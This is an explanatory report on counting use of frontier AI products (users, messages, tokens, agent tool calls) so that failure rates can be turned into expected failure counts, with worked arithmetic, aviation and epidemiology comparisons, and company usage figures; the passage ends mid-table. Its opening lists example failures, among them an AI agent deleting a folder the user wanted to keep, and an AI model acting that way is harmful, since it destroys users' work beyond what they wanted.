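# How much frontier AI systems are used: counting users, messages, tokens and agent actions as the basis for failure rates

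## Why a failure rate needs a count of use

Large language models are AI systems that produce text, code and actions on a computer in response to people's requests. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run the most capable ones and sell access to them. These systems sometimes fail, for example by inventing a court case, explaining how to make a poison, or deleting a folder the user wanted to keep. Researchers and companies usually report such failures as a rate, such as one per thousand answers. To work out how many failures happen in a day or a year, we also need to know how many answers the system gives. At one failure per thousand answers, a tool that gives a thousand answers a day fails about once a day, and a tool that gives a billion fails about a million times.

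Exposure is the amount of use during which a failure could have occurred, counted in a stated unit over a stated period, such as messages per day. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure in which they occurred.

AI companies count use in several units. A message, or prompt, is one input that a user sends to a chat product such as ChatGPT. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words. Other companies' software reaches a model through an API (application programming interface), and each call counts as one request, whatever its length. An agent is an AI system that can act by using tools, for instance to run code, edit files or send messages, and each use of a tool is a tool call. These counts do not rise in proportion to one another, since one message to an agent can set off several hundred tool calls. A model version is one fixed set of trained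 weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, which the company serves under a name or a dated identifier.

### The two formulas

Two lines of arithmetic connect rates with counts:

expected failures = failure rate × exposure

required rate = tolerated failures ÷ exposure

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies the expected-failures formula to language models, with the number of queries as the exposure and the estimated chance that a single answer fails as the rate.

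Suppose that a chat product receives one billion messages a day. If one message in a million leads to a harmful answer, the company should expect 1,000 harmful answers a day and 365,000 a year. The required-rate formula gives the failure rate needed to meet a chosen limit. To expect no more than one harmful answer a day, the company needs a rate of one in a billion messages, and to expect no more than one a year, it needs one in 365 billion. "Expected" means the long-run average. If failures average one a day and occur independently, about 37% of days will have none and some will have three or four.

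At this scale, similar success rates can produce very different numbers of failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) points out that a model that is right 99.9% of the time fails 1,000 times in a million queries, while one that is right 99.999% of the time fails 10 times.

The total also depends on what counts as a failure. The paper on prompt stress testing uses three definitions. The strict one covers only harmful answers, the medium one adds cases where the model should have refused but did not, and the broad one adds gibberish. Each definition gives a different failure rate, so the same number of queries produces three different forecasts.

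The unit of the rate has to match the unit of the count. Suppose the rate is again one harmful answer per million messages, but the company has announced only that it has 200 million weekly users. A forecast of harmful answers then also needs the average number of messages a user sends in a week, which the company has not published. At 35 messages, users send 7 billion a week and the expected number of harmful answers is 7,000. At 10 messages, it is 2,000. The 7,000 harmful answers might reach fewer than 7,000 people, since failures may cluster in the long conversations of a few users.

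The failures and the count of use also have to cover the same period and the same kind of use. A rate measured on chat answers does not apply to an agent's tool calls, even if both are counted in tokens.

### When a test finds no failures

Tests often turn up none of the most serious failures, which leaves no measured rate to multiply by a count of use. By the rule of three, if n independent trials, each of them checked, produce no failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who read or reported complication rates of zero. They credited the formula to Hanley.

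The derivation is short. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n trials pass is (1 − p) to the power n. The bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np is about −ln(0.05), which is 2.996, and p is about 3/n. If the true rate were any higher, a clean run would turn up less than one time in twenty. (This is a one-sided bound. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 3.7/n.)

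If a team checks 10,000 test messages and finds no harmful answers, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. For the product with a billion messages a day, a test that many teams would call thorough is therefore compatible with up to 300,000 harmful answers a day. To support a claim of one in a billion this way, the team would have to check three billion messages, which is three full days of the product's traffic.

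The 300,000 is an upper bound, not a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the 95% bound to be conservative may backfire when it feeds into further predictions or decisions. The paper recommends carrying the whole range of uncertainty through the calculation, along with whatever else is known about the event. A company that added up such bounds for fifty kinds of failure would get an implausibly high total.

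The rule holds only under conditions, and tests of AI systems break them easily:

- The trials must be independent. A thousand rewordings of one question come closer to one trial than to a thousand.
- The trials must resemble the use to which the bound will apply, including the same model version. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* found that language models' failures follow systematic patterns and do not spread evenly over the inputs. A test set that misses the bad region gives a clean result at any size.
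- Somebody must have checked each trial in a way that would have caught a failure. For medical trials with zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* asks how thorough the methods of detection were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. If the check catches only half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.
- The count must be zero. After one failure the bound is about 4.7/n.

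A provider that has served a billion messages and received no complaints cannot claim a failure rate below three in a billion, because nobody checked the messages. Drug regulators face the same problem because doctors and patients report side effects voluntarily. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against using these reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs. For an effect that appeared only after the drug went on sale, the guidance's preferred estimate is 3/n from the trials, even though this can overstate how common some effects are.

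A small test with no failures gives only a loose upper limit on the failure rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports eight failures in 100,000 runs of a model at one checkpoint, a saved stage of its training. At that rate, a batch of 512 runs, which the paper also uses, would contain 0.04 failures on average and would usually show none. The rule of three would then put the upper limit at about 0.6%, some seventy times the rate in the 100,000 runs.

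In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) go beyond counting failures directly by estimating the probability that each test query produces a given bad behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, so the team could forecast behaviour at up to a thousand times as many queries as it had tested. Anyone using such a forecast still has to supply the number of queries it should cover.

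### Two older cases: aviation and epidemiology

Other fields have argued about denominators for decades, and in aviation the choice of unit can reverse a safety ranking. The *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lists flights, hours flown, passengers boarded and passenger-miles (one passenger carried one mile) as common measures of exposure. Most researchers prefer flights, which they count as departures. Aircraft spend about 6% of their flight time in take-off, initial climb, final approach and landing, yet around 70% of the accidents that destroyed an aircraft happened in those phases. Extra hours at cruising altitude add very little risk, so carriers with long flights look safer per hour or per mile than carriers with short ones.

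The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has published accident rates for both kinds of carrier. The 1996 figures below come from its *Aviation Statistical Reports* for the larger airlines and its matching table for scheduled commuter carriers.

| Accidents in 1996 | Airlines | Commuter carriers |
|---|---|---|
| per 100,000 flight hours | 0.269 | 0.399 |
| per million aircraft miles | 0.0063 | 0.0186 |
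| per 100,000 departures | 0.450 | 0.313 |

The commuter carriers had about three times the airlines' accident rate per mile, but their rate per departure was about 30% lower. The average airline flight that year covered some 710 miles and the average commuter flight some 170, so the commuter carriers took off and landed about four times as often over the same distance. However, the commuter figure is based on only eleven accidents, and from 1992 to 1994 the commuter carriers had higher accident rates than the airlines in all three units.

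The same tables show how reclassification can change a rate. In March 1997, scheduled passenger aircraft with ten or more seats moved under the airline rules. Commuter departures fell from 3.5 million in 1996 to 0.7 million in 1998, and accidents fell from eleven to eight, but accidents per 100,000 departures rose from 0.313 to 1.131. The commuter category now held a smaller and different set of aircraft, so the higher rate is not evidence that any of them had become more dangerous. An AI company can shift a published rate in the same way by moving users from one product or model version to another.

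Aviation uses several units for failure rates. *Airline Safety*, a study of the decade to 1986, measured the risk of death per flight because statistical evidence indicated that the risk of a nonstop flight does not depend on its length. The FAA's targets for 2025, on the US government page *Aviation Safety*, use fatalities per 100 million persons on board for airlines and fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours for general aviation, which is mostly private flying. Comparing those two targets requires further data.

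Epidemiologists face a different difficulty because people enter and leave a study at different times. They add up the time each person was under observation and free of the disease, called person-time, and divide the number of new cases by the total. *Measures of Risk*, a lesson in a textbook from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives the example of a four-year study of heart disease in 2,100 women. Sixteen women developed the disease, but only 700 stayed under observation, free of disease, to the end. The women contributed 6,400 person-years, which gives a rate of 2.5 cases per 1,000 person-years. Dividing the sixteen cases by all 2,100 women and then by four years gives 1.9 per 1,000 per year, which is too low because it counts the women who dropped out as healthy for all four years.

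Person-time treats ten people followed for one year as equivalent to one person followed for ten years, which is right only if the risk stays constant. For many chronic diseases, the risk rises with age. If an AI harm builds up over months of conversation, a hundred users followed for one week are likewise not equivalent to one user followed for a hundred weeks.

The lesson also limits the denominator to the population at risk, so a rate of ovarian cancer divides by women only. Similarly, a rate of files wrongly deleted by AI should leave out chats in which the model had no access to files. When nobody has followed individuals, epidemiologists divide by the population at the middle of the year. The lesson divides 44,232 new AIDS cases in the United States in 2003 by an estimated 291 million residents and gets 15.2 per 100,000. The number of weekly users that a company announces on one date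 can serve as a similar denominator if it did not change much over the period, which is a lot to assume for AI products.

### Why outsiders want the counts

It is hard to tell whether AI is becoming safer in use because we lack a count of how much people use it. Public databases now hold thousands of incidents that involve AI. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the raw counts mix at least three things: how readily people notice and report incidents, how much people use the systems, and how often harm occurs per unit of use. If reported incidents double in a year while use triples, the rate of harm per unit of use has fallen by a third, assuming people notice and report the same share of incidents.

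Researchers have begun to work around the missing count of use. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) takes incidents from the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection that held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, and divides them by proxies for the amount of use. It also corrects for late reporting and uses Google search trends to separate a rise in incidents from a rise in public attention. Insurers also need failure rates, since they cannot price a risk without knowing its frequency. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of AI use with an index of AI incidents and finds use rising substantially faster. The evidence for this is limited because the comparison rests on three yearly data points, the incident index mixes near misses with actual harm, and consumer products dominate the usage index although the analysis is mainly about business use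 and agents.

Published usage figures are often unsuitable for calculating failure rates, because AI providers release them mostly to show customers and investors how large the companies are and how fast they are growing. A single large number is enough for that, in whatever unit and on whatever date the company chooses. A failure-rate calculation needs a count with a defined unit, a start and end date, the model version, and a split between chat and agents.

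The NTSB's *Current Procedures for Collecting and Reporting U.S. General Aviation Accident and Activity Data* (2005) explains that US airlines had to report their hours and departures to the government every month, and it judged the resulting figures accurate and stable. Private owners did not have to report, so the FAA estimated their flying from a survey. In 2002 about 52% of the owners in the sample replied, and the FAA could not reach a fifth of the sample because of errors in the aircraft register. The NTSB still used the survey to calculate accident rates for private flying, but asked the FAA for an independent way to check the hours.

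## Counting people: daily, weekly and monthly active users

When an AI company announces how widely people use its product, it usually gives the number of users. A daily active user is someone who used the product at least once on a given day, and weekly and monthly active users are people who used it at least once in a given week or month. Each person counts once, however much they used the product in that time.

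We can't convert any of the three measures into another without knowing how often people come back. For example, imagine two products. Product A has 100 million people who use it every day and 100 million occasional users, each of whom is active in one week out of ten, at random, and on only one day of that week. Product B has 1.1 billion of the same kind of occasional users and no daily users.

| Active users | Product A | Product B |
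|---|---|---|
| on an average day | 101 million | 16 million |
| in an average week | 110 million | 110 million |
| in four weeks | 134 million | 378 million |
| in a year | 200 million | 1,095 million |

The weekly counts are identical, yet B has almost three times A's monthly users and less than a sixth of its daily users.

Without data on how often people return, we can only estimate a range for weekly and daily users from a four-week count. The number of people active over four weeks is at least the count for the busiest week and at most the sum of the four weekly counts, which it equals only if nobody returns in a later week. A product with one billion users over four weeks therefore averages between 250 million and one billion weekly users. By the same reasoning, it averages between about 36 million and one billion daily users.

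### What the companies have announced

| Product | Company | Published figure | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 1.2 billion weekly users | December 2026 |
| Gemini app | Google | over 1 billion monthly users | October 2026 |
| Meta AI | Meta | over 1 billion monthly users | October 2025 |
| Copilot, all versions | Microsoft | over 150 million monthly users | October 2025 |
| Grok | xAI | 117 million monthly users | March 2026 |
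| Claude | Anthropic | none by mid-October 2026 | |

These are all American companies. Chinese assistants, such as ByteDance's Doubao, have large audiences too.

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users at a press briefing on 2 December, according to Faisal (2026) in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. It had already given that number in late September, when it wrote of "our collective 1.2B weekly users", as quoted in The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. The word "collective" makes it unclear whether the total includes people who use only OpenAI products other than ChatGPT. If OpenAI rounds to the nearest hundred million, the true count could be anywhere from 1.15 to 1.25 billion, and it could have moved by tens of millions over the autumn without changing the published figure.

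Active-user counts are comparable only when they cover the same period, and three reports of ChatGPT having a billion users did not all use the same one. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* put ChatGPT at one billion monthly users of its app in May 2026. AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), published on 31 July, gave no period in its headline. OpenAI later dated its first billion weekly users to August.

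At the December briefing OpenAI also announced more than 100 million paying subscribers, about twice the 50 million it had reported in February. Faisal points out that the February number covered only consumers, while the new one includes business plans. Search Engine Land reported more than nine million paying business users in February on top of the 50 million. Including them, the number of paying users grew by a factor of about 1.7 in nine months. One weekly user in twelve pays (100 million out of 1.2 billion) only if every subscriber used ChatGPT that week, and companies often buy licences for employees who rarely use them.

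Alphabet, Google's parent company, wrote in its earnings release of 28 October that the Gemini app "has reached one billion users". *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only the accompanying slides specified that these were monthly users. The earnings documents gave no figure for daily use. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, and therefore at least that many monthly users, so it is probably the larger product by either measure. It could have anywhere from 20% more weekly users than Gemini to nearly five times as many. Gemini's monthly total is also uncertain, since the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated it at 662 million in May, when Google was announcing 900 million.

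Not all of the Gemini app's billion users have access to Google's best model, either. Since 9 October, free accounts have had access only to Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three models they could use before, and Google offers Gemini 4 Argon only to paying customers. To estimate the number of failures from a failure rate measured on Argon, we would have to multiply the rate by those customers' use, and Alphabet did not publish how many there are.

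Meta's total is more than a year old. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told analysts in October 2025 that over a billion people used Meta AI each month, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates*. A year later he told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta launched in August 2026, according to Veiga (2026), *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*. This is not a count of active users, because some people sign up, look around once and never return. In the same results Meta reported an average of 3.64 billion daily users for Facebook, Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp together. That is the most people Meta could reach with AI through those apps on an average day, but it does not show how many used AI.

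A company's user count depends heavily on which products it includes. On its October 2025 earnings call, Microsoft announced 150 million monthly users for its family of Copilot assistants and 900 million for AI features across all its products. If we multiply a failure rate measured in Copilot conversations by the larger count, our forecast of Copilot failures will be six times too high. On the October 2026 call, Microsoft reported that Copilot's daily users had grown more than fivefold in a year. We cannot update the 150 million by multiplying it by five, because it counts monthly users.

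The Grok figure comes from the share-offering filing of SpaceX, xAI's parent company. The News in Data notes that SpaceX did not explain in the filing how it counts use of Grok inside the social network X. X's users can ask Grok about a post without leaving the site, so including or excluding this use could change the total a great deal.

For Claude there are only outside estimates of user numbers. For example, Sensor Tower estimated 245 million monthly users in May 2026, and Similarweb, which counted only the mobile app, estimated 157 million in August. Anthropic does publish some customer counts. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) states that the company's share-offering filing of 26 October reported 11,900 customers that spend more than $100,000. The number of people can't be worked out from the number of customers, because one such customer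 may be a law firm with 200 staff and another may be a software company that passes on requests from millions of people.

### How a company builds the count

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), which describes a dataset the company releases for researchers, defines an active user as someone who sent a message in the seven days before the start of a month. People who only opened the app are not counted. This suits failure rates better than counting visits, since the model cannot give a bad answer to someone who sent no message.

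Counting active users by the messages they send works less well for agents. In December OpenAI made Dots, an agent that keeps working on a task over time, available to paying users worldwide. If a user asks Dots on a Sunday to watch the household's bills and then writes nothing for two weeks, they count as inactive in both weeks, although the agent may be reading their bank statements every day.

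The dataset also counts users only in the last seven days of each month, so it misses people who used ChatGPT only earlier in the month. The count for the start of January covers 25 to 31 December, when many offices and schools are closed, so treating that week as typical of the winter would probably underestimate use at work and in education.

This OpenAI dataset covers only the individual plans (Free, Go, Plus and Pro) and excludes everyone under 18 and countries where ChatGPT does not operate. For one analysis of how people's use changes over time, OpenAI also removed banned users and people who sent no messages in the 28 days after they signed up. OpenAI has not said that the 1.2 billion figure follows the same rules, so it may well include teenagers and office workers whom the dataset omits.

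If a user count excludes some people, such as minors, the failure count has to exclude them too. Suppose a product has 100 million users, five million of them under 18, and researchers find 100 cases of some harm, 20 of them among minors. The rate for adults is 80 cases among 95 million users, or 0.84 per million. If the researchers divide all 100 cases by the 95 million adults, they get 1.05 per million, which is 25% too high, and they hide the rate among minors, which is 4 per million.

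Leaving banned accounts out of both the failures and the users can make some kinds of misuse look much rarer than they are. Banned accounts are few, so removing them hardly changes the number of users. But if a company bans people for using a model to write malware, most of the known malware cases may come from those accounts.

Companies usually report the number of accounts or devices as the number of people. Someone with a work account and a private one counts as two users, while a couple who share an account count as one. Some assistants can also be used without logging in, and companies can recognise these visitors only by clues such as cookies, small files that a website stores in the browser. A person who uses both a phone and a laptop then counts twice, and deleting the cookies adds another user. OpenAI's post gives no rule for counting logged-out use.

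Automated accounts also inflate the total. A script that sends one message a week counts as a weekly active user, and so does each of a thousand accounts that a spammer runs from one computer. When a company removes these accounts, its count becomes more accurate but falls, although no real person has left. If this happens between two announcements, a rate per user appears to rise only because the number of users is smaller.

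Duplicate accounts and scripts raise the count above the true number of people, while shared accounts and excluded groups lower it. There are no published estimates of these errors, so we can treat 1.2 billion as roughly right, but a 5% difference between two products or two dates may not reflect a real difference in the number of people.

### From users to person-weeks

Multiplying weekly users by weeks gives person-time in person-weeks, where one person-week is one person who used the product at least once in one week. If ChatGPT keeps 1.2 billion weekly users for a year, it accumulates

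1.2 billion × 52 = 62.4 billion person-weeks.

The rounding of the user count alone makes this uncertain by about 2.6 billion in either direction.

For a past period, we should add up the count for each week, because the latest count is too high for the earlier weeks of a growing product. OpenAI announced about 0.9 billion weekly users in late February 2026, 1.0 billion in mid-August and 1.2 billion in late September and again on 2 December. If we assume steady growth between these dates, the sum has three parts:

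- late February to mid-August: 24 weeks at an average of 0.95 billion, or 22.8 billion person-weeks
- mid-August to late September: 6 weeks at an average of 1.1 billion, or 6.6 billion
- late September to 2 December: 9 weeks at 1.2 billion, or 10.8 billion

The total is 40.2 billion person-weeks over 39 weeks. Multiplying 1.2 billion by 39 gives 46.8 billion, which is 16% too high and would make a failure rate about 14% too low.

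A monthly count gives only a range for weekly users. If the Gemini app has between 250 million and one billion users in an average week, that is 13 billion to 52 billion person-weeks a year. At a rate of one new case of some harm per ten million person-weeks, we would expect 1,300 to 5,200 cases a year for Gemini and about 6,200 for ChatGPT.

### Harms that build up in a person

Person-weeks suit harms that develop in someone over time, such as becoming dependent on a chatbot for company or coming to share a delusion with it. No single message causes these harms, so a rate per message would mean little. We need to know how many people were affected and how many were at risk.

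Weekly counts can include both new and existing cases, so adding them up may not give the number of people affected in a year. Suppose one in a thousand weekly users, or 1.2 million people, shows signs of emotional dependence on ChatGPT in any given week. Multiplying by 52 gives 62.4 million person-weeks with signs of dependence. The number of people affected over the year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same users show signs every week, to 62.4 million, if a completely different group does each week. To find out which is closer to the truth, OpenAI would have to follow the same accounts from week to week.

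A weekly count is also a poor measure of how long each person has been exposed. ChatGPT had about 1.0 billion weekly users in mid-August and 1.2 billion in early December, so at least 200 million of the December users were not active in that August week. Some were new and others had returned after a break. A harm that takes three and a half months of unbroken weekly use to appear could therefore have affected at most a billion of the December users.

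In a 0.1% sample of users who joined between October 2025 and May 2026, OpenAI found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. If the risk grows with the amount of conversation, a per-user rate measured on new users will be too low for established ones.

User counts also help estimate how many reported harms would have happened anyway. In any group of 1.2 billion people, an illness that begins in one person in 10,000 each year will begin in about 120,000 of them annually. A hundred reports of ChatGPT users developing the illness would therefore be no evidence that ChatGPT causes it. Researchers would need to show that the illness is more common among users than among people of the same age and background who do not use chatbots, or among heavy users than light ones.

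Some harms can affect only part of the user base. ChatGPT's voice mode has 250 million weekly users, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an interview with Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product. The rate of a harm that arises from talking with a lifelike voice should be calculated over these users, who are about a fifth of the total. Even that denominator is too large, because it includes people who only dictate text.

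### Why a user count does not give the chances to fail

The number of failures that can happen in any answer, such as invented quotations, depends on the number of messages, and a small group of users can send most of those. Two products might each have ten million weekly users. On the first, everyone sends five messages a week, for a total of 50 million. On the second, 99% of users also send five, but the other 1% send a thousand each, for a total of about 150 million. At one failure per million messages, we should expect 50 failures a week on the first product and about 150 on the second, where the heaviest 1% of users would encounter about two-thirds of the failures.

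A person's chance of seeing a failure varies just as widely. If each answer fails independently with probability p, someone who receives m answers sees at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. At one failure per thousand answers, that probability is 0.5% for five answers and 63% for a thousand. A claim that "one user in 200 sees a failure each week" is therefore true only for a particular mix of light and heavy users.

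Use can also move between products in ways that user counts do not show. The market research firm Comscore estimated that ChatGPT's share of American prompts to seven AI assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%, according to Rijo. Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels or a margin of error, so the exact percentages may be imprecise. But a shift of that size would move a large part of the country's expected chatbot failures from one company's product to another's, while ChatGPT's worldwide count of weekly users was still rising.

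## Counting messages and prompts

The number of messages is the best public denominator for a failure that can occur in any answer, such as an invented quotation, because a message usually gets one answer. The two counts differ slightly because a user can ask the model to try again and get a second answer without writing a new message.

Some other units sound similar but count different things:

- A turn is everything the system does between one user input and its next stop. In ordinary chat that is one answer. When the user writes to an agent, a single turn can take an hour.
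- A conversation is all the messages in one thread. Some people start a new thread for every question and others keep one going for months, so we can't convert conversations into messages at a fixed rate.
- A search can mean a question that people would once have typed into a search engine, or a web lookup that the model runs while answering. One message can set off several lookups or none.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) studied the consumer version of ChatGPT using OpenAI's internal data. The study drew on 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. However, the team picked individual messages at random for its main sample, which therefore doesn't show how many messages each conversation contained.

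### The published totals

In July 2025 the news site Axios learned that ChatGPT was receiving over 2.5 billion prompts a day, and OpenAI confirmed the number, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day*. Chatterji and colleagues report that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week that month, or nearly 2.6 billion a day. The two figures agree, allowing for rounding.

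On 4 August 2025, a few weeks after the study's count, OpenAI announced a higher total of more than 3 billion daily user messages, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025), a copy of a CNBC report. The user count in that announcement included business and education plans, which the study left out. If the message count also included them, that could explain part of the gap, and growth in those weeks could explain some of the rest.

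OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer total, so the latest one is sixteen months old. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* still lists 2.5 billion a day as the latest official figure, alongside more than one billion weekly users. Combining the two gives 17.5 messages per user per week, a third below the ratio for July 2025, but only because the two counts are a year apart.

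### An estimate for December 2026

To update the total, we can work out how many messages the average user sent in July 2025 and apply that to the latest user count:

18 billion ÷ 0.7 billion = about 26 messages per user per week

26 × 1.2 billion = about 31 billion messages a week, or 4.4 billion a day

This assumes that the average has not changed since July 2025. It could have risen, because people write more as they get used to the product, or fallen, because many users are now newcomers, who write less than established users.

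The evidence that people write more over time is OpenAI's finding that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. OpenAI compared each user's messages over the latest 28 days with those in the 28 days after the account was created. The data ended on 31 May 2026, so only people who joined before December 2025 could have reached six months. More importantly, a 28-day count rises if someone uses ChatGPT in more weeks, even if they write no more in each one. A person who goes from 20 messages in two active weeks to 30 in three sends 50% more messages, but still 10 per active week. For our estimate, we need the number per active week, which may have grown much less than 50%.

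Other evidence on individual habits is mixed. *How People Use ChatGPT* found that the earliest adopters still used ChatGPT the most and that use had grown among users from every sign-up period, according to *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), an economist's review of the paper. However, TechSpot noted from the same data that long-term users often go long periods without increasing their use, then write more after OpenAI launches a new feature. For Microsoft's Bing Copilot, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) attributes trends in the user population to differences between people who started at different dates, rather than to similar changes in individual users.

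The last period of rapid user growth provides a better test, because the change in the average then includes the effect of newcomers. ChatGPT handled about 451 million messages a day in June 2024, according to TechSpot. Its weekly users more than quadrupled in the year to August 2025, so it had at most 175 million a year earlier. That gives at least 18 messages per user per week in mid-2024, compared with 26 in mid-2025. The average therefore rose by up to about 40%, even though at least three-quarters of the users were new.

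Browsing data from American and other panels can separate the two effects more directly, and *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) does this for households. ChatGPT sessions per household in the panel tripled between October 2024 and July 2025. The paper attributes 65.5% of the increase to more households using ChatGPT, 14.9% to more sessions per household using it, and the remaining 19.6% to the two combined. These shares imply that the proportion of households using ChatGPT grew 2.3-fold and that sessions per household using it grew by 30%. Sessions are counted per month, so the 30% growth may again reflect more active weeks.

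Neither test covers the period after July 2025. Since then, some of the heaviest users may have moved their programming to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ChatGPT's share of American chatbot prompts fell sharply in the first half of 2026. The table shows how much the total depends on our assumptions.

| Assumption about December 2026 | Messages per user per week | Messages per day |
|---|---|---|
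| The total has not grown since August 2025 | 17.5 | 3.0 billion |
| The 500 million added users send half as many as the rest | 20 | 3.5 billion |
| The July 2025 average still holds | 26 | 4.4 billion |
| The average implied by OpenAI's August 2025 total still holds | 30 | 5.1 billion |
| The first 700 million users send 50% more, the others 26 | 33 | 5.7 billion |

A range of 3 to 6 billion messages a day covers all of these, with 4.4 billion as a reasonable middle value. The lowest row would be right only if the average fell back to roughly its 2024 level, which seems unlikely without a large shift to other products. At one failure per million messages, the range gives 3,000 to 6,000 failures a day. For rare failures, this factor of two is usually smaller than the uncertainty in the failure rate.

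### What OpenAI Signals publishes

Since February 2026, OpenAI has released data about ChatGPT messages through OpenAI Signals, the programme that also produced the 50% finding. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers a sample of messages sent between July 2024 and September 2026. It breaks them down by topic, by the user's age group and by whether they concern work, and it ranks countries by messages per person. Signals also tracks weekly users in each region, but only relative to their level in July 2023. The total number of messages people send can't be worked out from any of these data.

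As in the data on users, Signals covers only adults on individual plans, so it leaves out Codex and the business and education versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) also excludes people who have opted out of having their data used for training. Software sorts the messages into categories so nobody has to read them. OpenAI suppresses results for small groups and adds random noise to the statistics, which prevents anyone from working out what a particular person did.

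A share of messages can't serve as the denominator of a failure rate unless the total is also known. For example, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that 7.8% of messages in the second quarter involved making, analysing or finding images and other media. That would be 234 million messages a day if people sent 3 billion in total, or 468 million if they sent 6 billion.

A share can also fall while the number of messages rises. Between June 2024 and June 2025, work-related messages on consumer plans fell from 47% to 27% of the total, while the total grew from 451 million to 2.6 billion a day. Work-related messages therefore more than tripled, from about 212 million to about 700 million a day. Someone who saw only the shares might conclude that failures in work-related use were becoming less common.

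A country's rank does not show how much its use changed. In the first quarter of 2026, Japan moved from 43rd to 35th place in messages per person, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). Japan's use per person may have grown by 5% or by 50%, and it could have fallen if use in the countries just above it fell further. OpenAI warns that the changes reflect "relative movement, not total usage".

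We also have to check that a share and a total cover the same people before we multiply them. Harvard Gazette (2025) reported that adults aged 18 to 25 send nearly half of ChatGPT's 2.6 billion daily messages, which would be about 1.2 billion. But the share, around 46%, comes only from adults who had told OpenAI their age. If younger adults are more likely to give their age, they send fewer than 1.2 billion messages a day.

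Signals is more useful for comparing failure rates between kinds of use, because the total number of messages cancels out. Suppose that 20% of a representative sample of failures occurred in media messages, which make up 7.8% of all messages. Media messages would then fail at about 2.6 times the average rate, whether people send 3 billion messages a day or 6 billion. The comparison works only if the failures come from the same plans and months as the message shares, and if researchers sort failures and messages by the same rules.

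*How Organizations Use AI* (2026) covers business use that Signals leaves out, counting weekly messages, active users and output tokens for each organisation on ChatGPT Enterprise. It records a zero for weeks when an organisation had an active workspace but nobody used it. Dropping those weeks would overstate average use per organisation. The paper numbers weeks from the date each organisation adopted the product, which helps in studying how use develops after adoption. Calculating a failure rate for a calendar month instead requires total use in that month across organisations that adopted at different times.

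### Images, voice and search-like queries

In early November 2026, OpenAI's Adam Fry reported 250 million weekly voice users. He also said people were creating 1.5 billion images a week, according to Sacra, and that search-like queries had reached about 20% of Google's volume, according to ClawBeat.

The image figure can serve directly as a denominator. If one image in a million showed a real person in a sexual situation without their consent, we should expect 1,500 such images a week. The figure also offers a rough check on the message total. If every media message produced exactly one image, the 7.8% share would imply about 19 billion messages a week, or 2.7 billion a day. Many media messages only ask for analysis of a picture, which would raise the estimate. But one message can produce several images, and the share may have risen since the spring, and either would lower it. The estimate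 is consistent with the range of 3 to 6 billion a day but doesn't narrow it.

The voice figure is a count of people, so we can't work out from it how many spoken answers the model gave. To forecast how often the model mishears a question about a medicine, for instance, we would need the number of spoken messages.

ClawBeat gives two definitions for the search figure. It describes search-like queries as requests people would traditionally have taken to a search engine, particularly for up-to-date facts, but adds that OpenAI counts a search each time a question triggers a web search inside ChatGPT. Under the second definition, a question about a country's capital would not count if the model answered without searching the web.

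The choice could change the number a lot. If Google still handles about 5 trillion searches a year, 20% of that is 2.7 billion a day, or more than 60% of our middle estimate for all ChatGPT messages. Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, concluded from OpenAI's research that only 24% of prompts were pure search, which would be about 1.1 billion a day. The two figures may differ because OpenAI uses a broader definition of search, counts several searches for one message, or has a higher message total than we estimated. Until OpenAI publishes its search count, a rate of false answers per search could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

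### Converting between per-user and per-message rates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated, both per user and per message, how often people show signs of a mental-health crisis or of heavy emotional reliance on ChatGPT. These are rates of sensitive conversations, and the model may have responded well in most of them.

| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
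|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
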